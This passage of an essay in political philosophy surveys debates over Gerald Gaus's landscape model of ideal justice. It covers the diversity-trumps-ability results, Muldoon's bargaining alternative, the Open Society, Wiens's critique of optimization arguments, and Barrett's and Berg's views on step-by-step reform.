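Researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from this work. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, reviewed 2,662 works that cite Hong and Page and found ten that closely replicated or analyzed the model. Overall, they found that diverse teams do better on unpredictable problems and experts on predictable ones, with mixed results in between. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, noted that the model's original, extremely rugged landscape represents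 a problem that none of the searchers understands at all.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, changes the assumptions to make what he considers a fairer comparison and proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

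Gaus can accept these results because he needs only the claim that a group can get stuck in fewer places than its members can individually. The results would be a problem if he needed diverse teams to beat teams of experts, since ideals are supposed to be useful on moderately rugged landscapes, where the evidence for diverse teams is mixed. His weaker claim is true on any landscape and doesn't depend on the disputed theorem, but it requires the group's members to agree about which points are higher.

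### When people disagree about which way is up

Hong and Page's example of a problem was the design of a gasoline engine. Two engineers may approach it in very different ways, but they can test the finished engine and agree on how efficient it is. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, call the assumption that people will agree in this way "evaluative consensus." They consider it much more restrictive than the model's other main assumptions, because people with more diverse perspectives on a problem are also likely to disagree about what would count as solving it.

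Without that consensus, taking turns no longer works. Suppose the market socialist is stuck at BMBM, which she scores at 60, and hands over to a libertarian. He moves to MMMM, where markets control everything, because he scores it much higher. She scores it at 30, so she moves back on her next turn, and they could repeat this forever.

Gaus called the underlying problem the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. A radically different perspective may have a lot to teach us, but we will have great difficulty making sense of it. Both are true because people's values affect which features of a society they notice. Someone who cares about sanctity will notice differences between societies that a secular socialist ignores. She may therefore find possibilities that the socialist has missed, but for the same reason the socialist may see no point in them. Two people with the same values will agree about what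 counts as an improvement, but they are more likely to overlook the same things.

Gaus's reordering suggests that the dilemma is a matter of degree, since two socialists could agree on every score and still order the worlds differently. People can also use predictions made by someone whose values they reject. If the socialist trusted a libertarian enough to listen, he might convince her that officials with power over incomes would use it to reward their friends. She could then lower her score for BMBM without becoming any more libertarian. Much of what people learn from their political opponents may be predictions like this one.

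In Hong and Page's model, searchers also learn the exact value of any point as soon as they check it, but reformers can only predict how a proposed society would work, or try it and live with the results. A world that seems like a small step to the libertarian may be so different from anything the socialist knows that she can't judge it. Even if he searched on her behalf, using her own values, his proposals might then be no use to her.

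### Chains of conversation

Gaus proposed that people who can't learn from each other directly may do so through others. He adapted the idea of a "republican community" from the philosopher Fred D'Agostino's work on how scientists cooperate. Members of such a community share enough standards and concerns that some of them can use what others discover. They don't need to agree about everything, and one person can belong to several communities.

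In his example, an evangelical Christian and a radical atheist who would like to put her in an asylum will never exchange ideas directly. But the evangelical may talk to a Roman Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. An idea could pass along the chain in either direction, with each person restating it in terms the next can understand.

It is less clear how much of the idea would survive. If each of the three conversations had an even chance of conveying it, it would reach the other end only one time in eight. Four separate chains of the same length would raise the chance to about 41 percent, so Gaus was right to stress that these communities crisscross. But ideas may also change on the way. This one could lose all its religious content and reach the atheist as an insight about the value of regular gatherings. He might still find that useful,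 even if the evangelical would say he had missed the point.

Hankins and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem by adding communication errors to Hong and Page's model. Diverse teams still tended to do better than expert teams on difficult problems, but how much they gained depended on how their members worked together. A procedure that limited the damage from misunderstandings in one setting could make it worse in another, and in some cases misunderstandings helped. The study supports Gaus's hope that ideas can survive imperfect communication, but it doesn't resolve his dilemma because the searchers still agreed about which points were higher.

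Gaus also used the argument against the view, held by many philosophers, that people with different moral views should form separate communities of the like-minded. He thought this would deprive them of the people most likely to show them their mistakes. He said he was surprised to conclude that anyone who really wants to find the correct view of justice must live with people who hold mistaken ones.

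### Muldoon's alternative

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, published in the same year as Gaus's book, offered a way to benefit from diversity that requires less mutual understanding. Gaus built on Muldoon's ideas about diversity and wrote that he had learned a great deal from his work. D'Agostino's *How Can We do Political Philosophy?* (2018) treats the two as part of a new program in political philosophy that breaks with Rawls.

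Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or religion. He hoped this would leave a single standpoint from which everyone could agree. Muldoon starts from people as they are and privileges no perspective. In his account, people settle their social arrangements by bargaining. D'Agostino quotes his remark that bargaining "has the advantage of requiring very little agreement between the parties involved."

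Suppose an egalitarian and a religious traditionalist each score their country at 50 for justice. A higher inheritance tax would add 20 points for the egalitarian and subtract 5 for the traditionalist. Public money for religious schools would do the reverse. Each would veto the other's proposal if it came up alone, but the two reforms together would take both of them to 65. The egalitarian would then be accepting a reform she would never have found or wanted by herself. They don't need to share a scale of justice or understand why the other cares.

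Bargaining can therefore help people past a local optimum even when they disagree about which changes would make society more just. But the egalitarian may learn nothing about justice from the deal. What she gets also depends on what she has to offer. If the traditionalists had enough votes to fund their schools without her, they would have no reason to accept the tax. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's circumstances from them partly to stop the strong from using this kind of advantage. Muldoon's approach needs some limit on unequal bargaining power, which is hard to justify without a view of fairness that some of the bargainers may reject.

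Muldoon also supports experimentation. He and Gaus both drew on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living," in which people try out different ways of life and others can see how they turn out. On this view, philosophers should propose good methods for people to work out their own arrangements rather than describe the society they ought to end up with. People can reopen a bargain when an experiment turns out badly or somebody thinks of something better.

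Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, gives some support for keeping several experiments going. In her simulations, a group whose members each switched to any solution better than their own could outperform a group whose members always copied the best one available. If everyone copies the current leader, they may all end up at the same local optimum. But Wu's searchers, like Hong and Page's, can tell which solutions are better. If a country let its regions run schools differently, people might have plenty of evidence about exam results and still disagree about which region had done best.

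Gaus and Muldoon agree that diversity is a resource and that philosophers shouldn't design a society from above. They seem to disagree about what diversity is for. Gaus wrote *The Tyranny of the Ideal* for people who are convinced that perfect justice exists and want to know what it is. He tried to show them that they need their opponents to find out. Muldoon's bargainers don't need to believe in perfect justice. They make progress if each prefers the new arrangement to the old one.

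They also differ over what people have to accept. Gaus thought that some rules, such as those about violence, property and truthfulness, are so basic that a society can hardly function unless almost everyone follows the same ones. He called a version of such a rule "socially eligible" if everyone, or nearly everyone, has sufficient reason to consider it at least minimally worth endorsing and following. It may be far from anyone's favorite, but people can hold each other morally accountable for breaking it. People can strike a bargain without endorsing its terms in this way. The egalitarian might accept funding for religious schools only to get the tax, and try to cut that funding as soon as she has the votes. Gaus's agreements would probably be more stable, but they will be harder to reach.

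Gaus and Muldoon also differ over the social contract itself. Gaus thought that the contract tradition wrongly pictured living together on moral terms as a single decision to join or refuse. In fact, people accept some rules and reject others, and do so with different groups. This led him to question "the entire social contract approach," whereas Muldoon presented his theory as a new version of it. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a contract that people can keep renegotiating is no longer a single decision.

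### The Open Society

Gaus's own proposal was the Open Society, a framework of shared rules under which people with very different views of justice can live together and learn from each other. He took the name from the philosopher Karl Popper. One could ask whether the Open Society is itself another ideal. D'Agostino describes its features as design principles that many different sets of institutions could satisfy.

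The most basic principle is natural liberty, which means that people may do whatever the rules don't forbid. The rules should therefore mainly be prohibitions. Gaus favored this because it makes new ways of living easier to discover. Someone who wants to found a commune or raise her children in an unusual way doesn't first have to find a rule that allows it. The drawback is that new kinds of harm are also permitted until somebody prohibits them, so an experiment can harm people who never agreed to take part, as when a factory releases a new chemical.

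Jurisdictional rights give people authority over particular areas of life, such as their religion, home or property. Gaus argued that these rights "decouple the perspectives and so lessen the complexity of the system." If each family decides how to worship, a change in one family's beliefs has little effect on the others, and society doesn't have to decide which religion is best. In the NK model, this is like reducing the number of links between features. But people have to agree on which matters belong to the individual, and some of the deepest disputes are about this. Gaus accepted that this was true of abortion, where he hoped that leaving more decisions to regions and localities would at least reduce the hostility.

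Markets let people who see the world differently cooperate. An atheist and a monk can agree on the price of a barrel of beer even if the monk thinks of brewing as a form of prayer. They only need to agree on what they are trading and that both will be better off. Gaus called such exchanges bridges between perspectives. But the market socialist he describes wants people to vote on incomes and jobs, and thinks that great private wealth corrupts democracy. She could accept the market in beer and still object that relying on markets more generally favors her opponents. Gaus's argument supports having markets, but it doesn't settle how widely we should use them.

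Gaus also wanted laws to define prohibited behavior clearly, since people with different perspectives may not classify actions the same way. Beyond the most basic rules, he expected people to belong to many overlapping moral networks. His example is a professor who insists on strict standards of evidence at her university but doesn't berate her pastor for failing to meet them on Sunday. She may think he should meet them, but she has no standing to hold him to account. Overlapping networks give people room to try different moral rules while they keep meeting others who live differently.

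The Open Society can't include everyone, because some people will accept only the rule they rank highest and would prefer no shared rules to a compromise. Gaus hoped there would be few of them. D'Agostino doubts this, because he thinks people increasingly treat those with different social ideals as unworthy of moral regard. Gaus replied that this hostility is mostly about politics, and that Democrats and Republicans still share many rules and work together in neighborhood organizations like his own. His example shows that political opponents can cooperate on local problems, but it is weaker evidence that they will learn from each other about justice, since neighbors often get along by avoiding the subject.

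## Does the landscape model leave out how ideals are justified?

Gaus called the Open Society "the Nonideal" to set it apart from the perfectly just societies that other philosophers describe. Wiens thinks it resembles those ideals more than Gaus realized, because Gaus relied on the landscape model. The model starts with a justice score for every social world, so reformers can use it to ask how to reach the world with the highest score, but not to find out why that world deserves its score.

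In *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, Wiens describes his remarks as "cautionary rather than critical." Metaphors help people think about a complicated subject by leaving most of it out. For example, we can compare a disease to a heating system with a thermostat. When infections rise, more people get vaccinated, infections fall, and people stop getting vaccinated until the next outbreak. But anyone who thought this was all there is to public health would overlook the health budget and local attitudes toward vaccines. Wiens worries that philosophers who debate ideals have come to think about little except navigation.

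### Finding a summit and justifying one

Climbers who want to reach the top of Everest have to choose a route, but they don't have to ask whether Everest is the highest mountain, because surveyors have measured it. There is no comparable measurement of justice. If a Rawlsian thinks that a property-owning democracy would be perfectly just, and a libertarian thinks the same of the minimal state, they disagree about which point is the highest, and they can't settle this by comparing routes. In Wiens's terms, the climbers need the logic of navigation, while the Rawlsian and the libertarian need the logic of justification.

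Gaus wrote at length about whether people can score distant societies accurately, but Wiens points out that this is a question about collecting good data for a scoring procedure. Even if we knew exactly how a property-owning democracy would work, including what everyone would earn and how free they would be, we would still have to decide how just it was. Gaus's model includes the result of that decision but doesn't describe the reasoning behind it.

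### Where the scores come from

Wiens compares Gaus's scores to the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, education and income per person into one number. Statisticians calculate Angola's number from data about Angola, without needing to know its rank. They can then rank countries by their numbers. If Norway comes first, that is because its own health, education and income give it the highest number, not because it has beaten every other country in head-to-head comparisons.

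Gaus's justice scores are non-comparative in the same way. They are also primitive, meaning they don't summarize more basic judgments that one world is more just than another. Economists, by contrast, usually measure utility by starting with a person's preferences between options and then looking for numbers that represent them. Wiens thinks Gaus's scores are more like the pleasures and pains that classical utilitarians thought they could measure directly.

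Gaus started with scores because head-to-head comparisons can form a cycle, in which we prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if we compare three societies by liberty, equality and security, and prefer whichever of two societies does better on at least two of these.

| Standard | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A | B | C |
| Equality | B | C | A |
| Security | C | A | B |

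A beats B on liberty and security, B beats C on liberty and equality, and C beats A on equality and security. None of the three is best, so there is no ideal to look for. Giving each one a numerical score rules this out, since three numbers can't each be higher than the next in a circle. Wiens objects that Gaus avoided the problem only by assuming it doesn't arise. Gaus could instead have assumed that the comparisons never form a circle, which is much less controversial than assuming that we can measure justice on a cardinal scale.

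That weaker assumption would guarantee an ideal, but not the cardinal scores that reformers need to weigh losses of justice against gains. Reformers could still construct such scores from comparisons, as economists construct cardinal utilities from preferences. If someone considers her present society exactly as good as an even chance of the best and the worst societies on her list, we can place it halfway between the two. So Gaus could have built his landscape on comparative judgments without changing its peaks and valleys.

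### Wiens's alternative

Wiens thinks that philosophers who justify an ideal are solving an optimization problem, which he describes with four components:

- *X* is the set of possible social worlds.
- *R* is a ranking of those worlds by the philosopher's evaluative criteria.
- *K* is a set of constraints, which are the philosopher's assumptions about how society works. *S*(*K*) is the set of worlds that fit them.
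- *C*(*R*, *S*(*K*)) is the set of best worlds, meaning those in *S*(*K*) that rank at least as high as every other world in *S*(*K*).

A shopper faces a problem with the same structure. *X* contains every possible basket of goods, *R* is her preferences, and *K* is her budget. Her best basket is one she likes at least as much as any other she can afford. In political philosophy, a theory of ideal justice is a set of principles that describes what the best worlds have in common. A philosopher justifies the principles by showing that they hold in the highest-ranking worlds that fit her assumptions.

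Nozick started from a state of nature, in which people have rights but no government. They have to enforce their rights themselves, which they do unreliably and with a bias in their own favor. On Wiens's reading, Nozick proposed the minimal state as the best solution to this problem, so he was comparing it with other arrangements, although he didn't present his argument that way.

Rawls made his comparisons explicit by having the people behind his veil of ignorance choose between his two principles and rivals such as utilitarianism. Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, emphasizes that the ranking must not depend on the principles it is used to support. If Rawls had ranked societies by his two principles, a society that realized them would obviously have come first, and nobody who doubted the principles would have learned anything. Instead, the people behind the veil judge societies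 by more basic interests in things like liberty, equality, welfare and community.

In Gaus's model, a Rawlsian can use the two principles to score societies from the start. This is enough if she only wants to know where her own ideal lies, but she can't use the resulting landscape to persuade a libertarian that it is the right one.

Brian Kogelmann objects that Wiens explains the scores by a ranking but leaves the ranking itself unexplained. Wiens answers that he needs to show only what role a ranking plays in justifying an ideal, so he can leave the ranking's content to individual philosophers. Gaus could say much the same about his scores. But Wiens's model also includes the philosopher's constraints, which matter a great deal.

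### The best of a limited range

Nobody can compare every possible society in every detail, so philosophers make the task manageable with assumptions about things like people's motives and the available technology. A philosopher who assumes that everyone cares only about their own pleasure will compare only societies of such people. The society she identifies as ideal is the best of those, but a society she didn't consider might be better.

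In the earlier example of ten social worlds, world 8 was the ideal, with a score of 9. A philosopher whose assumptions ruled out worlds 7 to 10 could judge the remaining worlds correctly and still conclude that world 4 was the ideal, because its score of 7 is the highest among them. If reformers in world 5 followed her advice, they would end up on the lesser peak that Simmons wanted them to avoid.

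Wiens argues that this can happen even to someone who makes optimistic assumptions. The best society in favorable circumstances need not be the best of all, because circumstances can be better than ours without being better than all the others we could bring about. Rawls, for example, assumed that nearly everyone complies with the principles of justice, but also that their society has no contact with others. A society that traded with its neighbors and learned from them might do better by his own standards, even if compliance were less than perfect. To rule this out, Rawls would have to compare his ideal with societies he deliberately left aside.

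Wiens uses this point to argue against treating such an ideal as a target. Suppose a philosopher has found the best society that fits her idealistic assumptions, and proposes its principles as our long-term goal. Wiens thinks we should instead realize the principles of the best feasible society, whatever its circumstances. To show that her principles are the same, she would have to identify the best feasible society. But then she could take the goal from that society and would no longer need her ideal. This resembles Barrett's redundancy objection, except that it concerns targets instead of benchmarks.

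Wiens says that a reformer who can't identify the best feasible society can't establish that her ideal is the right goal either. This is true, but reformers rarely establish anything so firmly. The best society under favorable assumptions could still be a reasonable guess at the best feasible one. Wiens's argument does show that defenders of an ideal need some evidence that this guess is a good one.

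### Is the Open Society an ideal?

Wiens reads Gaus's case for the Open Society as another optimization argument. Gaus asked how people with very different views of justice could cooperate and learn from each other. He considered only societies in which people disagree deeply, often fail to understand each other, and can't predict the results of unfamiliar reforms. He also assumed that people can cooperate only if they hold each other accountable to some common rules.

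Wiens finds two criteria for comparing these societies in Gaus's reasoning, though Gaus didn't list them. Other things equal, one society is better than another if it accommodates diverse perspectives more effectively, or if it does more to sustain cooperation based on accountability.

Gaus defended natural liberty by comparing it with two alternatives. If the rules prohibited everything they didn't explicitly permit, someone who wanted to found a commune would have to wait for a new rule. If they allowed new practices only when people could justify them to others, she would have to justify the commune first, and might not know whether she had succeeded. Gaus preferred natural liberty to both because it leaves more room for experiment. He also thought it gave clearer guidance than a requirement to justify new practices.

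He defended jurisdictional rights, such as freedom of religion, by comparing them with a system in which groups bargain over specific claims. Under that system, a new religion would need its own agreements on matters such as public funding and representation. These could upset the bargains existing groups had made, and Muldoon's bargainers might well have the same problem.

Wiens concludes that Gaus's argument has the same structure as those of Rawls and Nozick, so at best it identifies the highest peak in one part of the landscape. Gaus didn't show how this peak compares with peaks elsewhere, whether we live in that part of the landscape, or how much we would have to give up to reach it. He could reply that the Open Society is a "meta-peak," a better kind of ideal because it lets people explore all the other peaks. But Wiens says this would make it a peak on another landscape, made up of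 strategies for moral progress. Gaus would still have shown only that it is the best strategy under his assumptions.

Reformers who aim for the Open Society could therefore face a version of the Choice. Suppose a country lets companies sell any chemical that it hasn't banned. A law requiring them to prove that new chemicals are safe would take the country further from natural liberty but might make it more just. Anyone who treated the Open Society as a target would have a reason to oppose that law.

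The danger is smaller for the Open Society than for an ideal such as market socialism. Many countries already have religious freedom, private property and extensive markets, so they are much closer to the Open Society, and people there can judge its remaining features with more confidence. This would not be true of a country with a state religion and a planned economy.

Wiens also questions whether Gaus managed to do without a shared perspective. Gaus wanted to avoid "normalization", his word for assuming that people share the same standards or describe the world in the same way. Wiens argues that Gaus still had to settle which societies to consider and what made one better than another in order to compare them at all. Gaus accepted that every theory has to begin with some categories. An economist who believes that value depends entirely on what people value still has to distinguish valuing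 from sleeping. But Gaus didn't go on to sort perspectives into reasonable and unreasonable ones, which was what mattered to him.

This is a good defense of his general model of a perspective but a weaker defense of the Open Society. Someone who ranks societies by how well they accommodate diversity has already taken a position on what makes a society better. Gaus's argument that people need their opponents to discover perfect justice supports that position, but it has no force for people who value the purity of their way of life over discovery.

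### Which of Gaus's replies succeed?

Gaus also denied that he still depended on a metaphor. In his view, a metaphor is often the first stage in building a model. Early researchers thought of electricity as a liquid and tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Later researchers could describe electricity without comparing it to a liquid. Gaus thought philosophers could likewise now discard the mountain range metaphor, because the NK model defines its terms mathematically.

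But this doesn't answer Wiens, who had already noted that formal models also leave things out. The random contributions in the NK model help researchers study how interactions produce peaks, but a random number can't be a reason to think one society is more just than another.

A better reply is that Gaus left out the logic of justification on purpose. He wanted a model that fit any ideal theory, whether its defenders appeal to a social contract, natural rights or religion, so he couldn't build in one account of how to justify an ideal. Wiens accepts this and thinks the omission becomes a problem only when Gaus recommends a society of his own and overlooks how much his argument resembles those of ideal theorists.

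Gaus was also right that a ranking alone can't represent the Choice. In his market socialist example, a ranking would place BMBM above BMMM, but it wouldn't show that BMBM is further from the ideal. The socialist needs a separate measure of distance for that. Gaus cited the economist Anthony Downs, who adapted Hotelling's model of shops along a street to the positions of political parties. Voters may rank the parties, but a party deciding how to change its program also has to know where it stands relative to its rivals.

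This is a good reason to prefer Gaus's model for questions about reform, but not to reject Wiens's. Someone could add a measure of distance to Wiens's set of worlds and study both justification and navigation. Gaus thought it misguided to ask which model was right, because different models give different insights.

Gaus's remaining objection is that Wiens's account makes ideals both too easy and too hard to find. They are too easy because almost any search for the best option produces one. A government facing a famine might compare three rationing schemes and pick the fairest. It has options, a ranking, constraints and a best option, but nobody would call the starving country perfectly just. Gaus thought Wiens could describe the Open Society as an ideal only because Wiens's definition is this loose. Gaus also called the Open Society's features "maximal," meaning that no alternative is better,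 without claiming that any set of them is the single best.

Wiens's 2022 version partly meets this objection. It defines an ideal as the best scenario that fits a philosopher's idealistic assumptions, which describe circumstances better than the actual ones. This excludes the rationing scheme, but it may also exclude the Open Society, because Gaus assumed that people disagree deeply, misunderstand each other and can't see far ahead. His most optimistic assumption was that few people would refuse to share any rules with those who disagree with them. So Gaus seems to be right that the Open Society is not an ideal in the same sense as Rawls's perfectly just society. But Wiens's point about constraints matters more than the dispute over the word "ideal", and it applies to maximal options too, since an option can only be unbeaten among the alternatives that somebody has considered.

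Gaus also thought that Wiens made ideals too hard to find, because to be sure that a world is the best, we would have to compare it with every other possible world. Gaus didn't think Plato or Thomas More had done this. They imagined a society in which people treat each other with full justice and declared it ideal without ranking the alternatives, much as a teacher can give an exam a perfect mark without reading the others.

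He added that coming first in a ranking isn't enough, since the best of our options might still be terrible. Gaus quoted a passage in which Rawls, after mentioning the Holocaust, asked whether life on earth would be worthwhile if no reasonably just society were possible. Learning that some society was "ranked first in our option set" would not have reassured Rawls.

This shows that we sometimes want to know how just a society is, as well as whether it is more just than the alternatives. But a teacher can recognize a perfect exam only because she has a marking scheme in which full marks on one question don't rule out full marks on another. If more equality sometimes means less freedom, perhaps no society can get full marks for both. We would then have to compare societies that balance the two differently to say which balance is best. So Gaus's method works only for someone whose standards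 never conflict, or who has already settled how to trade them off.

### What Wiens's later book changes

Wiens (2024) shifts attention from ideal principles to models of ideal societies in *The Best and the Rest*, a book draft that he published the following year under a slightly different title. He had argued before that philosophers use comparisons to select a set of principles as ideal. He now argues only that they use comparisons to select a model, and asks what we can learn from that model. He still counts Gaus among the philosophers who reason this way.

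The draft opens with Rousseau, who thought citizens should live under laws that reflect a shared vision of the common good. In his model society, all citizens attend an assembly, form no parties, and vote for what they believe is good for everyone, not just for themselves. Wiens argues that even if we agree this society is ideal, our agreement gives us no reason to adopt Rousseau's principle over its rivals. The comparisons that support Rousseau's society are liable to support a conflicting one too, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. He presents this as a burden of proof that defenders of ideals can't meet with the standard methods of political theory, not as a proof that they are wrong.

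Wiens thinks the model can still help us understand what the principle means. It is hard to see how people with conflicting interests could share a vision of the common good. Rousseau's assembly shows one way they could do so, which is to share a commitment to voting as impartial citizens even though their private interests differ. We can learn this from the model without believing that the society would be desirable. Wiens had already suggested in his essay that the Open Society could similarly help us explore how liberty, diversity and moral progress fit together.

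In the published version, *From the best to the rest*, Wiens (2025) keeps both parts of this argument. He rejects idealistic models as guides to what we should do, but recommends them for clarifying the concepts we use to explain and evaluate politics. He also keeps the draft's chapter titled "Indeterminate and Arbitrary."

Wiens's challenge to ideals is deeper than the one in Gaus's book. Gaus doubted that people could know enough about unfamiliar societies to identify the best one, while Wiens doubts that the usual reasoning would single out one society even if people had that knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a philosopher finds that common ownership works best among very generous people, while private property with high taxes works best among people who are only somewhat generous. Both groups are more generous than we are, so both societies could count as ideals. She can't tell from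 her comparisons how much generosity to assume. She could assume as much as possible, but almost any institutions would work well among people who were generous enough.

She might reply by including people's motives in her description of each society, as Gaus's model allows. All the societies would then belong to one landscape, and she could look for the highest point without first choosing how generous to assume people are. But she could avoid Wiens's problem this way only by comparing societies with every combination of institutions and motives, including many that nobody has observed, and that would require the kind of knowledge Gaus thought nobody had.

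## How should reform proceed when the ideal is out of sight?

If nobody can tell which society is ideal, reformers could set the ideal aside and deal with the injustices they can see. They would find the cause of each one, change the law or custom responsible, and move on to the next. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, calls this approach problem solving and thinks reformers need it. But he agrees with Simmons that it is not enough, because institutions affect one another. He also thinks these interactions prevent reformers from using an ideal as a guide, so he looks for a third approach.

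### Why fixing one problem at a time can fail

Barrett describes two ways in which solutions can interfere with each other. Combinatorial complexity means that the combined effect of two institutions is not the sum of their separate effects, so two reforms that would each help alone can do harm together. Transitional complexity means that one change can make a later change easier or harder to make.

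Barrett illustrates both with generous welfare programs and open borders. Each might make a country more just, but together they might be disastrous if new arrivals made the programs cost more than the country could pay. Even if the two would work well together, opening the borders first might reduce public support for welfare, so that the country never got both. Barrett presents these effects as possibilities. He mentions some evidence that immigration weakens support for welfare, but his argument doesn't depend on it, and another pair of reforms could serve as the example.

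Some invented scores show how the two kinds of complexity differ.

| | Neither reform | Welfare only | Open borders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reforms combine badly | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| The reforms combine well | 50 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

In the first row, a country should adopt one reform and stop. This row has two local optima, as on Gaus's rugged landscapes. The second row has only one peak, and every step toward it is an improvement. A country that expands welfare first and then opens its borders reaches 80. If it opens its borders first, voters may no longer be willing to pay for welfare, and the country then stays at 60 even though the better society is only one change away.

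A society can therefore get stuck even on a smooth landscape. Gaus's model doesn't capture this because, as Barrett points out, it assumes that a society makes progress toward another by becoming more similar to it. Barrett instead measures progress toward a goal by how likely a society is to reach it and how long that will take. These measures can conflict, since a revolution might be faster if it worked, while gradual reform might be more likely to succeed.

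Transitional complexity often takes the form of lock-in or backlash. Lock-in occurs when a reform prevents further changes, often because it creates a group with the power and the motive to defend it. Backlash occurs when people respond to a change by trying to reverse or undercut it. Barrett's examples of changes that provoked backlash are the prohibition of alcohol in the United States and the Fugitive Slave Act. The Act required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and it hardened northern opinion against slavery, which shows that backlash can also serve justice.

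These historical cases are stronger evidence than the immigration example. It is fairly easy to document that a law provoked resistance or created a lobby, but evidence that one reform makes an otherwise helpful one harmful is as scarce here as it was for Gaus's landscapes. So reformers probably have better reason to worry about the order of their reforms than about local optima.

### Three predictions and a moving target

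Ideal theory seems well suited to such a world, since someone planning a whole society has to consider how its parts fit together and in what order to introduce them. But Barrett argues that this planner would have to predict which societies we could eventually reach, which of those would be the most just, and which changes today would lead there. He thinks we can't make any of these predictions confidently enough to justify giving up an improvement close at hand.

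Gaus's neighborhood constraint already casts doubt on the second prediction. Barrett also uses Gaus's explanation that the doubt grows with distance because errors multiply. Any prediction about the effects of a higher minimum wage will be somewhat wrong, and so will any prediction about the effects of a lower corporate tax rate. A prediction about both changes contains both errors, plus a new one about how the changes interact. Suppose a reformer has a 90 percent chance of being right about each feature of a new society, independently of the others. She will be right about every feature 73 percent of the time if there are three, but only 4 percent of the time if there are thirty. She can also correct her beliefs about the minimum wage by watching what happens when it rises, but she can't do this for a society that nobody has built.

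Errors also multiply over time. To judge whether a reform leads toward the ideal, a reformer has to predict how people will respond to it, how others will respond to those responses, and so on for decades. She also has to foresee wars and inventions. Barrett finds it deeply implausible that anyone could have predicted the institutional changes that followed from the printing press or the internet.

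Gaus came to stress this problem in his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), which took up the economist Friedrich Hayek's worry that an open society is too complex for anyone to govern. He drew on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting. The most talented forecasters can sometimes see five to ten years ahead, but even they do little better than chance much beyond that. A society would probably need far longer than ten years to reach a distant ideal.

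In *Ideal Theory as Faith*, Jones (2022) compares ideal theory with apocalyptic thought and asks what grounds anyone has for believing a description of the ideal society. Rawls wanted ideal theory to rest on reasons that other people should accept, and he considered religious belief unsuitable for guiding a society collectively. This contrast between ideal theory and religious belief is harder to maintain if the case for an ideal depends on predictions that nobody can make reliably.

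We can still predict some things about the distant future. Someone in 1920 could have predicted with some confidence that countries which had given women the vote would not take it away. Barrett doesn't need to deny this, because his question is whether such predictions are good enough to justify a fairly certain loss today. But his argument requires that we can predict the effects of smaller reforms reasonably well. Like Gaus's, it therefore applies only to societies whose institutions interact to a moderate degree.

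Even a correct description of the ideal might not stay correct. Suppose a country decided in 1975 that the ideal news media would consist of a few well-funded public television channels, and spent thirty years creating them. It would have finished around when its citizens began to get their news online. An ideal can also change because reformers learn more on the way. "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes," Gaus wrote, adding that we might even find we have already passed it.

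Karl Popper concluded in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that it is futile to move toward an ultimate political aim if the aim may change considerably on the way. The steps already taken may lead away from the new aim, and a society that changes direction runs the same risk again. Muldoon has a similar objection to Rawls. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he thinks it unrealistic and counterproductive to assume that citizens have access to a complete and final theory of justice.

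Reformers can't aim at principles of justice alone, even if, as a defender of Rawls could argue, those principles stay the same while the institutions that best realize them change. Of three people who accept Rawls's two principles, one might favor free markets, another a welfare state and the third socialism, and they would disagree about whether nationalizing health care was a step forward.

Popper's word "futile" still seems too strong. Someone who leaves New York for Boston and then decides to go to Portland, Maine, has not wasted her journey. Two versions of an ideal often have much in common, and steps toward the earlier version are wasted only if they don't also help with the later one.

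### Is a provisional ideal enough?

Several defenders of ideal theory accept that our picture of the ideal will be incomplete and will change, but think it can still guide reform. Berg builds such a picture from what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, some for the sake of humans, some for the animals and others for the environment. Reformers would collect features of the ideal society that most people can accept, check whether they would work together, look for a morally acceptable route to that society, and revise the picture as they learn more.

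Berg uses climate change to show why reformers need something to aim for. Some propose dropping iron filings into the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If we compared two otherwise similar societies, we would prefer the one that left its oceans alone. But if the science worked out, adding iron might be part of the best route to a stable climate, and we would see this only by thinking about our goal. The example supports having a goal, though a stable climate is much more modest than a perfectly just society. Berg concedes this, but warns that reformers who have only modest goals may get stuck once they achieve them.

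Berg cites polls from the United States to show that people agree on more than one might expect. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, had the support of 88 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats. About 80 percent of Americans wanted a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children. But Medicare already exists, so support for it doesn't give reformers much direction. The citizenship proposal is a reform, but people can favor it without having any ideal in mind.

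Barrett has objected that this is generally true of obvious features, such as the absence of slavery, but whether a less obvious feature belongs to the ideal depends on what else the ideal includes. Suppose people agree on 15 of 20 features and leave five open. If each open feature can be present or absent, 32 different societies fit the description, and an agreed feature that works well in one may do harm in another. Berg admits that an incomplete ideal may have large gaps, perhaps on questions as central as racial justice, and that it is not guaranteed to be correct.

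Revising the ideal later need not be a disaster. Berg suggests that in the 1990s people could probably not have agreed to include same-sex marriage in their ideal, but might have agreed on civil unions. Civil unions no longer look ideal, yet they were a reasonable step toward marriage equality. Berg adds that reformers will sometimes be less lucky and have to backtrack. In the 1990s it would have been hard to tell whether civil unions would lead to marriage equality or hinder it. They might have satisfied enough people to end the campaign for marriage, in which case the provisional ideal would have blocked the better one.

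In his doctoral dissertation, *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, Carroll (2021) agrees with the critics that a static ideal is inadequate because theorists know too little and the social world keeps changing. He proposes a dynamic ideal theory instead. An ideal that its supporters expect to revise is less dangerous than one they treat as settled, but they still have to decide how much to give up for it today.

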